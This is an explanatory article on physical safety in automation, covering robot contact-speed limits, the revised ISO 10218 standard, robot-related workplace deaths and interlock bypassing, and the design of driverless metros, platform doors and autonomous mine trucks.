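For the skull and forehead, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum force of 130 N, a stiffness of 150 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. These values give a maximum energy of 0.056 joules, roughly what a 100-gram apple gains by falling six centimetres. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 192 mm/s, which is below the teaching speed in a fenced cell and about 1/26 of the UR10e's top speed.

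A payload lowers the speed limit by adding to the moving mass. At a moving mass of 20 kg, the limit is 177 mm/s. It never falls below 160 mm/s, however heavy the robot, because a head that is free to move recoils from the blow. A head against a wall cannot recoil, so a crude estimate uses only the robot's mass in the same formula, which gives a limit of 106 mm/s at 10 kg and 75 mm/s at 20 kg. OSHA therefore expects the risk assessment to cover both passing and sustained contact, and states that robots must not touch sensitive regions such as the face, temples and throat.

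Softer body parts, or those that tolerate more force, allow higher speeds. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of the limits, points out that when pressure is the constraint, the permitted speed is also proportional to the contact area, so halving the area of a tool's tip halves the speed. The review favors newer experiments over the specification's single worst-case numbers because the experiments measure impacts directly, separate the onset of pain from the most pain people will tolerate, and report how results vary between people. Better data might well permit faster robots for some contacts, but a designer would then have to decide what fraction of people the limit should protect.

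This method relies far less than a fence on assumptions about where people are, but more on assumptions about which part of the body the robot hits, what the gripper is holding, and whether the person has room to recoil. Manufacturers can limit the energy of a collision by building a weak, light arm or by adding force sensors that trigger a stop. A small arm can still be dangerous if it holds a knife, and OSHA warns that even a robot with a 3 kg payload can be used in a very dangerous application.

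### The 2025 revision

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for its installation. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition, and the robot part grew from 50 to 95 pages and the installation part from 72 to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The United States adopted both parts as R15.06-2025 in October 2025.

Much of the growth comes from absorbing ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the editions and finds that the separation formulas moved to a normative annex, which users must follow to comply, while the method for measuring contact forces moved to an informative annex, which offers guidance. The new text also ties separation monitoring more closely to functional safety, the discipline behind the failure rates and performance levels described earlier.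 ANSI lists two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of the milder class, and cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions, where the 2011 edition had just a few.

The change in vocabulary may matter more. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the committee's working group now advises against the word "cobot", because only a whole application can be collaborative, not a robot by itself. According to a summary by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the new definition of an application includes the robot with its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The contact formula supports assessing the whole application, since the permitted speed depends on payload and contact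 area, neither of which the robot's manufacturer knows. An arm that is safe with a foam gripper therefore needs a new assessment if the gripper is replaced with a screwdriver.

The revised ISO 10218 allows a robot to work without a fence, but only inside a workplace whose owner controls who enters. According to ISO (2025), the standard's second part excludes places to which the public or non-working adults have access.

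### How many robots have left the fence

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed that year. It does not divide them into collaborative and fenced ones. Sales of arms marketed as collaborative would be a poor substitute, because a factory can put such an arm behind a fence and run it at full speed, or use an ordinary robot in a collaborative application by adding the right external equipment. A useful count would have to cover the application in each cell.

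Market forecasts suggest that collaborative robots are gaining ground. Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30* cites an Interact Analysis estimate that revenue from them will grow by 17.8% a year in China and 11% elsewhere. The IFR expects installations of all industrial robots to grow by 7% to 8% a year, reaching 806,000 in 2029. These growth rates are only loosely comparable because the first forecast is for revenue and the second is for installations. Neither forecast shows how many of the new robots will work beside people.

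### Robots that fall when they stop

All the methods so far ultimately rely on stopping the robot. Standing still is a good safe state for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged humanoid robot needs continuous control to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person who triggered the stop.

By a crude calculation, if a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, more than 35 times the contact speed calculated above for a 10 kg robot and a human forehead. A real robot may fold at the knees or lower itself first, but then its safe state is sitting or lying down, and like the quadcopter it needs power to get there.

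Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the trade association MTA, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not address industrial sites. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says work on the new standard began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. In June 2026 the document, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft under review.

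According to ISO's *Robotics*, the draft's scope includes legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It is again limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. The draft deals only with the robot itself. The committee will develop a separate second part on installing these robots in applications, where most of the questions about separating them from workers arise.

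Few factories have had to answer those questions at scale. About 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report on the federation's figures. Carmakers that test them typically use fewer than ten, and some of the machines collected training data and had no production task. A fence is still the simplest safeguard for trials of this size, but it has to stand further back than the arms can reach. The 1.7 m robot can fall outwards from anywhere its feet may be, so a light curtain must stand at least 1.7 m beyond that area, and further if the robot is carrying something.

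## Why are people still hurt inside guarded machines?

A fence keeps people away from a robot while production runs smoothly. But people have to go inside when a part jams or a sensor gets dirty, and also to set up a new product, clean or make repairs. Safety can then no longer depend on the cell being empty, so everything that could reach a person inside must stay still until that person has left. This is harder to guarantee because it has to hold even when something is wrong with the machine and a technician is trying to get it running again.

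### What the death records show

The US national census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the census's short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read every match to confirm that a robot was involved. The study found 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was stationary in 34 of them and mobile in seven. In at least 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot struck or pressed the person while moving under its own power. Die-casting and injection-moulding robots accounted for six deaths, welding robots and forklifts for four each, and presses for three.

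At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records describe the work for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs can come up several times in a shift.

Maintenance is mentioned in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 in the second. Better records probably explain much of the rise, since the later descriptions also include the type of robot far more often. If so, the later share of 73 per cent is closer to the true figure than the overall 59 per cent. Layne treats all such figures as lower bounds.

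The total is uncertain as well. Layne thinks he missed some deaths, because he did not search for words such as "manipulator" and some descriptions were too thin to classify. Researchers at NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Layne also works, had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Keyword searches can also overcount. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also one who died of natural causes.

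These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each roughly five-year period, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests the risk per robot fell, though much of the growth may have been outside the United States.

Records from other countries also link robot accidents to maintenance, though less strongly. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents in Japan most commonly happened when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises an older Swedish series of 36 injuries, of which 15 happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation. Robots normally spend far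 more time producing than under repair, so the risk per hour was probably higher during repair and set-up.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. This total covers injuries of all kinds, so it is not comparable with Layne's count of deaths.

Some injuries happen when only part of a person's body is inside a robot cell. A floor mat that detects a person's weight can't detect a hand reaching in from outside. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to OSHA, calls for guards that detect individual limbs and for ways to limit finger amputations after contact.

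Robot-related injuries are still hard to count, even with newer data. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) also had to rely on a keyword search. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that injury databases lack standard codes for robots and details of how each accident happened. Those details have to come from individual cases.

### Four deaths and the assumptions behind them

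In July 1981, a worker at a Japanese transport machinery factory was servicing faulty equipment next to a robot when the robot's arm pressed into the worker's back, causing fatal internal injuries. Japanese specialists call this accident the Urada case. Fujimori, a former head of a Tokyo safety training centre, describes it in a report on Japan's robot rules and says that many robot accidents in the country follow the same course. Something goes wrong, a worker steps in for a quick fix, and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation.

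The failed assumption was that a robot standing still would stay still. It may only be waiting for a signal, and fixing a fault can send that signal and start the robot moving.

Japan had no rules specific to industrial robots at the time. In 1983 it added rules that require employers to prevent dangerous contact during operation, for instance with a fence, and to take separate precautions during teaching and inspection. Official guidance also accepts a rope or chain with a no-entry sign, provided the employer makes sure workers know about it. Sanderson and colleagues consider ropes and chains only a warning.

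Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes the production line as having six zones separated by retractable walls. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept running.

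Both sides in the lawsuit agreed on what most likely happened. A robot in zone 150 had reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch, failed to pull it free, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150. To reach the hitch safely, she should have gone back out and used the door to zone 140. Instead, she climbed over the wall, which stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform. Because she had not opened that door, zone 140 stayed live and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.

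After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture, although a hitch was still in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause such an error. A robot from zone 130 then brought in the next hitch and crushed her head.

The design assumed that people would enter each zone only through its own door and that an "empty" reading meant there was room for another part. The sensors checked for hitches, so even a correct reading would not have shown whether a person was there.

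Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes how a robot pinned a 38-year-old technician on a car-parts line where stoppages were frequent. Co-workers said one of the line's transfer robots had trouble when sensors failed to detect a part on a rack. The technician was kneeling in front of that rack when the robot started. Opening the gate should have tripped two light curtains and stopped the robots, but his co-workers found the gate shut, its key inserted and the cycle in automatic. He had not put his own lock on the key. Whatever the exact sequence, the controls allowed the robot to run with the gate shut and a person inside.

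In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robot installation company and was there to check the machine, which lifted boxes onto pallets. The Korea Times (2023) carried an early report that the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box. A police official rejected this a day later, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Camera footage indicated that the man had walked up carrying a box, which probably triggered the robot.

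If the police account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the assumption that nobody would be holding a box within reach was wrong. Cutting the power or adding a separate sensor for people might have helped, whereas better box recognition would not have.

### How often people defeat the guards

None of these four accounts describes anyone deliberately disabling an interlock, but the practice is common. The German accident insurers began studying it in 2003 because nobody had a reliable estimate of how often it happened or why (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). The study, which drew on 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, found that people defeat about 37 per cent of protective devices, temporarily or permanently (KANBrief, *Machine safety*, 2012). The practice is also widespread on newer machines.

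People are still hurt inside guarded machines, often because there is no safe way to set up the machine, adjust it or find a fault. According to DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, workers have to bypass a safety device on some machines before they can do maintenance. For example, someone who needs to watch a part as it jams can't if opening the door stops the machine.

The 37 per cent is a share of devices, but the probability bound derived earlier uses a share of operating time. If each defeated device were out of action for one hour in 100, the average over all devices would be 3.7 hours in 1,000, nearly four times the bypass rate in the earlier invented example. If the defeated devices were permanently out of action, the average would be 370 hours in 1,000.

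The IFA, DGUV's research institute, ran a later survey between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports the institute's estimate that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, and that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Management mostly tolerates the tampering. The lower percentage does not show an improvement, because it is a share of machines, while the earlier 37 per cent was a share of devices. A machine can have several devices, so the share of machines with at least one defeated device could be higher than 37 per cent even if the share of defeated devices had not changed.

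The sample is also a weakness. DGUV recruited 839 respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Safety specialists who choose to answer such a survey may well come from companies where tampering is a known problem. But the survey could also miss some tampering, because workers have reasons to hide it from safety specialists.

### Measuring the temptation

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, the designer looks for reasons people might have to defeat an interlock before choosing which interlock to use. The designer lists the tasks people perform on the machine, including set-up, cleaning and fault-finding, and the operating modes available for each, then considers whether someone can do the task in a permitted mode with the guard working. The designer also considers what that person would gain by defeating the interlock, such as speed,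 convenience or a better view. The IFA publishes an assessment matrix for the same purpose.

If a task is impossible with the guard working, somebody will almost certainly defeat the guard, and the designer needs to change the machine or add a suitable mode. If the task is merely slow, the temptation depends on how often the task comes up. In an invented example, a cell jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift. Clearing a jam takes five minutes through the gate and one minute with the interlock defeated. Using the gate every time adds 48 minutes of work, a tenth of the shift.

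The standard also includes making the interlock harder to defeat, for instance by mounting it out of reach or using a coded switch that responds only to its own counterpart. These measures alone don't eliminate the 48 minutes, and people who want that time back can look for another way into the machine.

### Rule-breaking or bad design

Many accident reports focus on the person who broke a rule. Sanderson and colleagues investigated a death at an American die-casting company in July 1984. An experienced operator had entered the robot's working area with an air hose, perhaps to clear scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a steel post. He had just completed a week of training that warned against this, and coworkers had warned him too. The investigators conclude that the major factor "may have been the victim's behavior", and recommend strict enforcement of the rules.

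Their own evidence supports a different emphasis. The safety rail had unguarded gaps of 32 and 19 inches (81 and 48 cm). The company had put up the post to stop erratic arm movements, and neither the operator nor management had noticed that the robot could trap someone against it. Colleagues had seen the operator inside while the robot was running, so the company could have learned that its barrier did not keep him out. After his death, the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps.

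The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION takes the opposing view, arguing that neither workers nor employers would defeat a device for no reason, so both must see something to gain. Research by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory on computer-controlled machine tools supports this. According to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, the research identified poor machine design as a major factor in operators defeating guards, which they often found impractical.

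The survey evidence favours the second view. Carelessness can explain a single accident, but it is a poor explanation for tampering with more than a third of protective devices. Design is only part of the explanation, because managers decide whether to accept tampering. EUROGIP reports a statistically significant link between accidents and management's tolerance of frequent tampering. This does not prove that tolerance causes accidents, because a machine that is hard to use safely could lead to both. In *Case 318*, the technician had not used his lock, but the state regulator also cited the employer, not for the first time, for lacking proper lockout procedures, training and inspections.

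The Holbrook lawsuit centered on a similar dispute. Prodomax, which built the line, argued that no design could stop a user determined to get around a machine's safeguards. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is not liable for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The District Court held that Prodomax had foreseen people climbing between zones, because it had installed the walls partly to prevent this. The judge added that the line might still have been as safe as one could reasonably expect. No jury decided that question, because the case ended in a confidential settlement halfway through the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man whose wife was killed by factory robot settles mid trial*.

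Whether an entry was the worker's fault makes no difference to a guarantee, so the designer has to estimate how often people will enter, including those who break the rules.

### Making entry safer and rarer

*Lockout* means cutting off a machine's energy and securing the switch with a padlock, so nobody can restart the machine until the person working on it removes the lock. It protects against the quick restart that an interlocked gate may still allow. In OSHA's *Case Study 2*, opening the gate of a robot cage turns the machinery off but does not isolate its energy or lock it out, so a worker inside is in danger if somebody reactivates a robot.

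Technicians can't always lock out a machine, because they may need power to find a fault or move a stuck arm. Lockout also protects them only from the machines it isolates. Even if Holbrook had locked out zone 150, the robot from zone 130 could have reached her in zone 140.

For work that needs power, the technician can use a special operating mode, such as the slow manual mode described earlier. This raises the same boundary problem, because the mode has to cover every machine that can reach the person. Holbrook, for example, used a hand-held control to move one robot while another was running automatically.

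Within hours of her death, the factory reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped the whole line, or at least zones 130, 140 and 150 together. This also stops production in zones where nobody is working. The extra loss may be modest on a line where each zone feeds the next, because one stopped zone soon holds up the others anyway.

In a sound *trapped-key* system, a worker can take the key out of the control panel only when the machine is off, and needs that key to open the gate. Carrying the key inside also prevents a restart. Michigan State University describes a death in which the trapped-key system had several faults. Taking the key out of the panel put the robot in manual mode but left the power on. The gate opened without the key, and one end of the control panel had no barrier. The worker went in through that opening to clean sensors.

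He would not have needed to enter if he could have cleaned them from outside. Designers can place sensors and lubrication points near the fence, or let a jammed part slide out through a chute too narrow for a person. They can also prevent jams, for instance with a fixture that holds parts more firmly. In the invented cell, suppose that better fixtures halve the jams to six a shift, and that outside access cuts the safe method to two minutes. The safe method then takes six minutes a shift longer than the shortcut, down from 48, and clearing a jam no longer puts anyone within the robot's reach.

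## Why can a metro run without a driver?

A robot cell is safe mainly because people stay out of it while the robot runs. A metro has to bring crowds, including children and people who are drunk or in a hurry, within a step of moving trains. Yet metros have run trains with no staff on board since the 1980s. They can do this because a metro has its own enclosed track, which leaves the control system very little to decide.

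The rails steer the train. Normally no road crosses the track, so the train doesn't meet cars or cyclists, and one signalling system controls all the other trains on the line. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep most pedestrians away from the track, except at platforms. An automatic system therefore only has to control when the train starts, how fast it goes, where it stops and when its doors open.

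The industry ranks lines by *grade of automation* (GoA), according to what staff on the train still have to do.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver runs the train by sight, with no automatic protection. |
| GoA1 | A driver runs the train, and a protection system intervenes if the driver misses a signal. |
| GoA2 | The train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and handles emergencies. |
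| GoA3 | An attendant on board works the doors and drives the train in an emergency. |
| GoA4 | The train runs unattended. Any staff on board are there for other reasons, such as customer service. |

A GoA2 train already starts, stops and controls its speed automatically. Most of the work needed to reach GoA4 is replacing the person who watches the track and the doors.

### From Kobe to China

Automated metros began in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, followed by Lille, France, in 1983, according to Ville, Rail & Transports' *Le tour du monde des métros automatiques*. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km (*World Report on Metro Automation*, 2020). Five years later the total was 2,279 km in 60 cities, or 11 per cent of the world's metro length (UITP, *Global Metro Figures 2024*, 2025).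 The percentages in that report imply about 116 lines.

The total seems to depend on which lines are counted. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km in 2023. Both figures are now well out of date. *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), a bulletin from China's urban rail association (中国城市轨道交通协会), reports that mainland China alone had 1,925 km of GoA4 line by 30 June 2026. Unattended lines made up 45 per cent of the urban rail that China opened in the first half of 2026.

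Converting an old line to driverless operation requires new software, and International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports UITP's view that the operator also has to replace or heavily modify the trains and add protection at the platforms. UITP estimates that operators can recover the cost within a decade if they convert a line when its equipment is due for replacement.

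### A limit the train can always stop within

Older signalling divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train in each at a time. Many unattended lines use *moving-block* control instead. Each train continually reports its position by radio, and a computer sends it a point that it must not pass. This limit usually lies a short distance behind the rear of the train ahead and moves forward with that train.

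Let d be the distance to the limit, v the train's speed, t the time before the brakes take effect, and b the braking rate that the train can achieve even in poor conditions. The train can stop in time if

v × t + v² / 2b ≤ d.

The highest permitted speed is therefore

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt.

Suppose t is 2 seconds and b is 1 metre per second squared. With 300 metres to the limit, the train may travel at up to 81 km/h. With 100 metres left, it may travel at up to 44 km/h, and at the limit the permitted speed is zero.

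If a train obeys this rule at one moment, it can keep obeying it, because the train ahead only moves forward and so the limit never comes closer. The control system doesn't have to predict what the train ahead will do, because the train behind would have room to brake even if the one ahead stopped instantly.

Metros usually split the work between two systems. *Automatic train operation* drives the train according to the timetable. *Automatic train protection* enforces the limit by applying the brakes if the train goes too fast. A fault in the driving software can make the train late or the ride jerky, but it can't cause a collision as long as the protection system works. As with the wall in the robot's corridor, the safety proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

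The guarantee depends on the brakes achieving the rate b, on trains not rolling backwards, and on the system tracking the position of every train. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, both control computers on a train failed, and the train disappeared from the signalling system. A driver who came to take it to the depot drove it the wrong way and hit another train, injuring 213 people. The protection system did not intervene because its model of the line no longer contained that train.

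Standing still is a train's normal safe state, but the train has to move eventually. After an earthquake derailed an automatically operated train in Japan in 2021, a dispatcher switched the power rails back on about ten minutes later to move the train to a nearby station by remote control. This caused an electrical fault, with sparks and smoke under the floor. Stopping in a tunnel is also dangerous when there is a fire on board, so it is often safer to let the train reach the next station.

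### Dividing up the driver's other duties

A driver also notices a person on the track, a coat caught in a door or a smell of burning. On an unattended line, the designers have to assign each of these hazards to equipment or to staff elsewhere. The international standard IEC 62267 sets safety requirements for automated urban railways of this kind. The table shows a typical assignment of the hazards.

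| Hazard | Equipment | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Someone falls from the platform | Platform doors prevent it, or sensors stop the train | Check that the track is clear before trains restart |
| A door closes on a passenger | The train can't leave until its doors have closed and locked | Help the passenger |
| An object lies on the track | Fences keep it out, or a sensor stops the train | Remove it and inspect the line |
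| Fire breaks out on board | Detectors raise the alarm, and the train continues to a station | Speak to the passengers and evacuate the train |
| Passengers climb out of a stopped train | Door sensors alert the control room | Stop nearby trains, cut the power and go to the train |

Equipment has to handle any hazard that can kill someone within seconds, leaving staff to handle the rest once the trains have stopped. An accident in Taichung, Taiwan, shows the danger of relying on staff to respond to a fast hazard. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the track while a driverless train was standing still. Attendants alerted the control centre, but it needed 20 seconds to apply the emergency brakes remotely. The train moved off and hit the crane.

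### Doors, gates and sensors

*Platform screen doors* are a wall along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Full-height doors close off the track completely or almost completely, while half-height gates reach roughly to a person's chest or head. In the older UITP count reported by International Railway Journal, 85 per cent of stations on automated lines had platform doors.

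The best evidence on the effect of these barriers comes from suicides, which are a harder test than accidental falls because the person is trying to get past the barrier. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies from four cities.

| City | Fall in suicides after installation | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 59.9% | Based on five-year averages, with no significant shift to platforms without doors |
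| Tokyo | 76% | All seven later deaths were at stations with half-height gates |
| Seoul | 89% | All three later deaths were at stations with half-height gates |
| Shanghai | 90.9% | 100% with full-height doors, 79.2% with 1.5 m gates, 60.2% with 1.2 m gates |

These studies compared the same stations before and after doors were installed, or stations with and without doors. None assigned doors to stations at random, so other changes in a city may explain part of the decline. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because in Shanghai the effect grew with the height of the barrier. The differences between cities are harder to interpret. Hong Kong's figure may be lower partly because some of its platforms still had no doors.

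The numbers of deaths are also small. If a group of stations would have had ten deaths without doors but had none with them, the true reduction could still be as low as about 70 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The review's finding that full-height doors eliminated suicides is therefore good evidence of a large effect, but not proof that the remaining risk is zero.

*Suicide patterns on the London Underground railway system, 2000–2010* reports that full-height doors in Seoul cost 120 to 150 per cent more to install than half-height gates. At those prices, a city that could afford full-height doors at ten stations could fit gates at 22 to 25. If the gates prevented 79 per cent of deaths, as the taller ones did in Shanghai, and the stations were equally risky, the gates would save more lives in total. But an operator that wants to take the driver off the train needs good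 protection at every platform, so the deaths that gates fail to prevent matter more for that purpose.

Some unattended lines, such as Vancouver's SkyTrain, have no platform doors, so they have to detect people on the track and stop the train. A train that enters a station at 60 km/h, with the same brakes and delay as before, needs 172 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about ten seconds, so the system can prevent a collision only if the person falls at least that long before the train would have arrived. If the person falls later, braking only reduces the speed of impact.

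Cameras could give staff some time to respond by alerting them while a person is still on the platform. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance*, a study of the Stockholm metro, reports fewer suicides and attempts after the system's introduction. But it describes platform doors as the single measure with the strongest evidence in station areas.

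### Why old stations are difficult

Platform doors have to line up with train doors. Montreal's older trains have four doors on each side of a car and its newer ones have three, so fixed platform doors would suit only one type. Vancouver's operator long considered platform doors infeasible for the same reason, and began a new study in 2023 only because new trains were about to replace the oldest ones. Sofia's metro installed ropes at 12 busy stations, which rise to let passengers through. Osaka Station's underground platforms have a costlier system, in which a scanner identifies each arriving train and the panels slide to match its doors.

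Curved platforms are a problem for platform doors because carriages are straight. Beside a platform that curves with a radius of 300 metres, the gap along a 20-metre carriage varies by about 17 cm, so doors built along the platform edge leave extra space between the doors and the train. An old platform edge may also be too weak to carry a wall of doors that must withstand the air pressure from passing trains.

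Owners must then decide whether the doors' benefits justify the cost. Belur and colleagues cite a study that put the cost of installing them in Hong Kong at HK$2 billion and found that the savings from fewer deaths and disruptions were greater. Such a result depends on the value the analyst puts on a life. The metro pays for the doors, while most of the benefit goes to passengers, train crews and families who would otherwise have lost someone.

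### Hazards that the doors create

A person can get caught in the space between a platform door and a train door. METRO Magazine's *Man dies after being trapped by subway doors* (2016) reported that a departing train dragged and killed a 36-year-old man caught this way at Gimpo International Airport Station in Seoul in October 2016. If both sets of doors can lock with somebody between them, an interlock that checks only the locks will let the train leave. The usual remedies are to make the space too narrow for a person or to put a sensor in it.

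Staff can also override the protection. On Shanghai's Line 15 in January 2022, an elderly passenger became stuck between the train doors and the platform doors. Staff who saw this operated the controls wrongly and took the platform door out of the safety circuit. The train then moved and fatally injured the passenger.

Doors also need repairs, which can bring workers to the track side. Seoul installed its doors in a hurry after a 2003 subway fire in the city of Daegu. It released emergency funds, fitted the first doors in late 2005 and planned to have them at every station by 2010, according to Seoul Solution. In May 2016, an arriving train killed a 19-year-old worker surnamed Kim while he was repairing a faulty door at Guui Station. The Korea Times reported that his employer, a subcontractor, had 125 employees to look after 7,700 doors at 97 stations.

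Rules required repair workers to go in pairs. According to a union statement in Asia Business Daily's *5th Anniversary Memorial Ceremony for 'Guui Station Kim' Tragedy Held*, investigators identified understaffing, which led to breaches of that rule, as a cause of the accident. Kyunghyang Shinmun mentions two similar earlier deaths, one of a worker repairing a platform door at Seongsu Station in 2013 and one of a worker at Gangnam Station in 2015.

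As with maintenance inside a robot cell, a fault in the boundary gave someone a reason to cross it while the machine was live. A second worker can watch for trains, but only if enough staff are on duty. Closing the track during repairs is more reliable, though it delays passengers.

### A train that left in the wrong direction

On 1 June 2019 an unattended train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama set off backwards from the Shin-Sugita terminus. It travelled about 24 metres and hit the buffers at the end of the track, injuring 17 of the 25 passengers. No person or object had entered the track, so better platform doors would not have prevented the crash.

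The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a broken cable that had carried the direction signal to the motor controller. The cable had probably rubbed against a steel part as the train vibrated, until it broke. Without the signal, the controller used the direction stored in its memory, which was the one the train had arrived in.

The station equipment should have prevented the departure, but it received its information from a different circuit, which showed the correct direction. Nothing on the line checked which way the train was actually moving. According to SoraNews24's *Driverless train reverses by accident in Japan injuring over a dozen passengers* (2019), three staff members were monitoring the train, but none noticed the reversal before the emergency stop.

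So the safety system had checked a command and assumed that the train had followed it. A sensor on a wheel could have revealed the error almost immediately. The Japan Transport Safety Board also found it likely that the operator, the train maker and the equipment maker had not done enough to agree on the design and its specifications. Each company could have built its own part correctly while relying on a wrong assumption about another company's part.

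### Why main lines still have drivers

Most ordinary railways lack the closed track that makes driverless metros possible. Roads cross them at ground level, trees and animals get onto them, and many types of train share them. In the Australian state of Victoria, most of the network has no fence, according to *The effectiveness of installing trackside fencing in preventing railway suicides*. On European Union railways, excluding metros, about 2,200 to 2,800 people a year died by suicide from 2010 to 2023, and 841 people died from other causes in 2023, according to *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance*.

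Enclosing only part of a line may move the danger elsewhere. Belur and colleagues describe a Swedish trial that put a one-metre fence between the tracks at one of seven stations. Suicides fell by 62.5 per cent there but rose by 162 per cent at the other stations, though a trial this small can't establish that the fence caused the rise. Covering a whole route with sensors is expensive. Caltrain, a commuter railway in California, paid $1.5 million to install camera detection at four sites, plus $325,000 a year to run it.

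Higher speeds make detection even harder. With the brakes and delay assumed earlier, a train needs 291 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 1,077 metres from 160 km/h. A main-line train travelling at 160 km/h would have to detect an obstacle more than a kilometre away, even at night and around bends.

Main-line trains often run too fast for their drivers to stop within the distance they can see, on the assumption that the track ahead is clear. An automatic train that detects obstacles as well as a driver does might therefore hit no more people and vehicles than trains do now. But drivers also sound the horn, slow down for anything odd beside the track, warn other trains, and look after passengers when a train stops far from a station. A railway without drivers has to give these jobs to other people or to machines.

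The Japanese operator JR Kyushu has automated only part of the driver's job. On its Kashii Line, trains drive themselves with no qualified driver on board, but an attendant sits in the cab to look out for obstacles and make emergency stops.

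## What happens when a mine, port or warehouse is closed off?

A mine, container port or warehouse is easier to close off than an ordinary railway, whose operator doesn't control the roads that cross it or the people who live beside it. Each of these sites has a single operator who decides who comes in, what they drive and where they may go. But some staff still have to work inside, so these sites often use rules and radio signals instead of the walls a metro uses.

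### How a mine makes room for driverless trucks

In an open-pit mine, haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by NIOSH, reports that driverless trucks began commercial work in Chile and Australia in 2008. It cites a count of 1,070 such trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia.

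China has since overtaken Australia. The trade publication Mining Technology put the number of autonomous trucks in July 2025 at 2,090 in China and 1,024 in Australia. A year later, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counted 5,684 worldwide, including 3,843 in China. The 2026 total includes trucks that are "autonomous-ready", so fewer than 5,684 run without a driver.

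The mine's staff survey its roads and enter them in a digital map. The control system then assigns each truck a path and reserves the stretch ahead of it, known as the *permission line*. Crewed vehicles in the same area carry equipment that broadcasts their position and shows the trucks' permission lines on a screen. The control system also sets a virtual boundary around each crewed vehicle, and a truck brakes if its path would cross that boundary.

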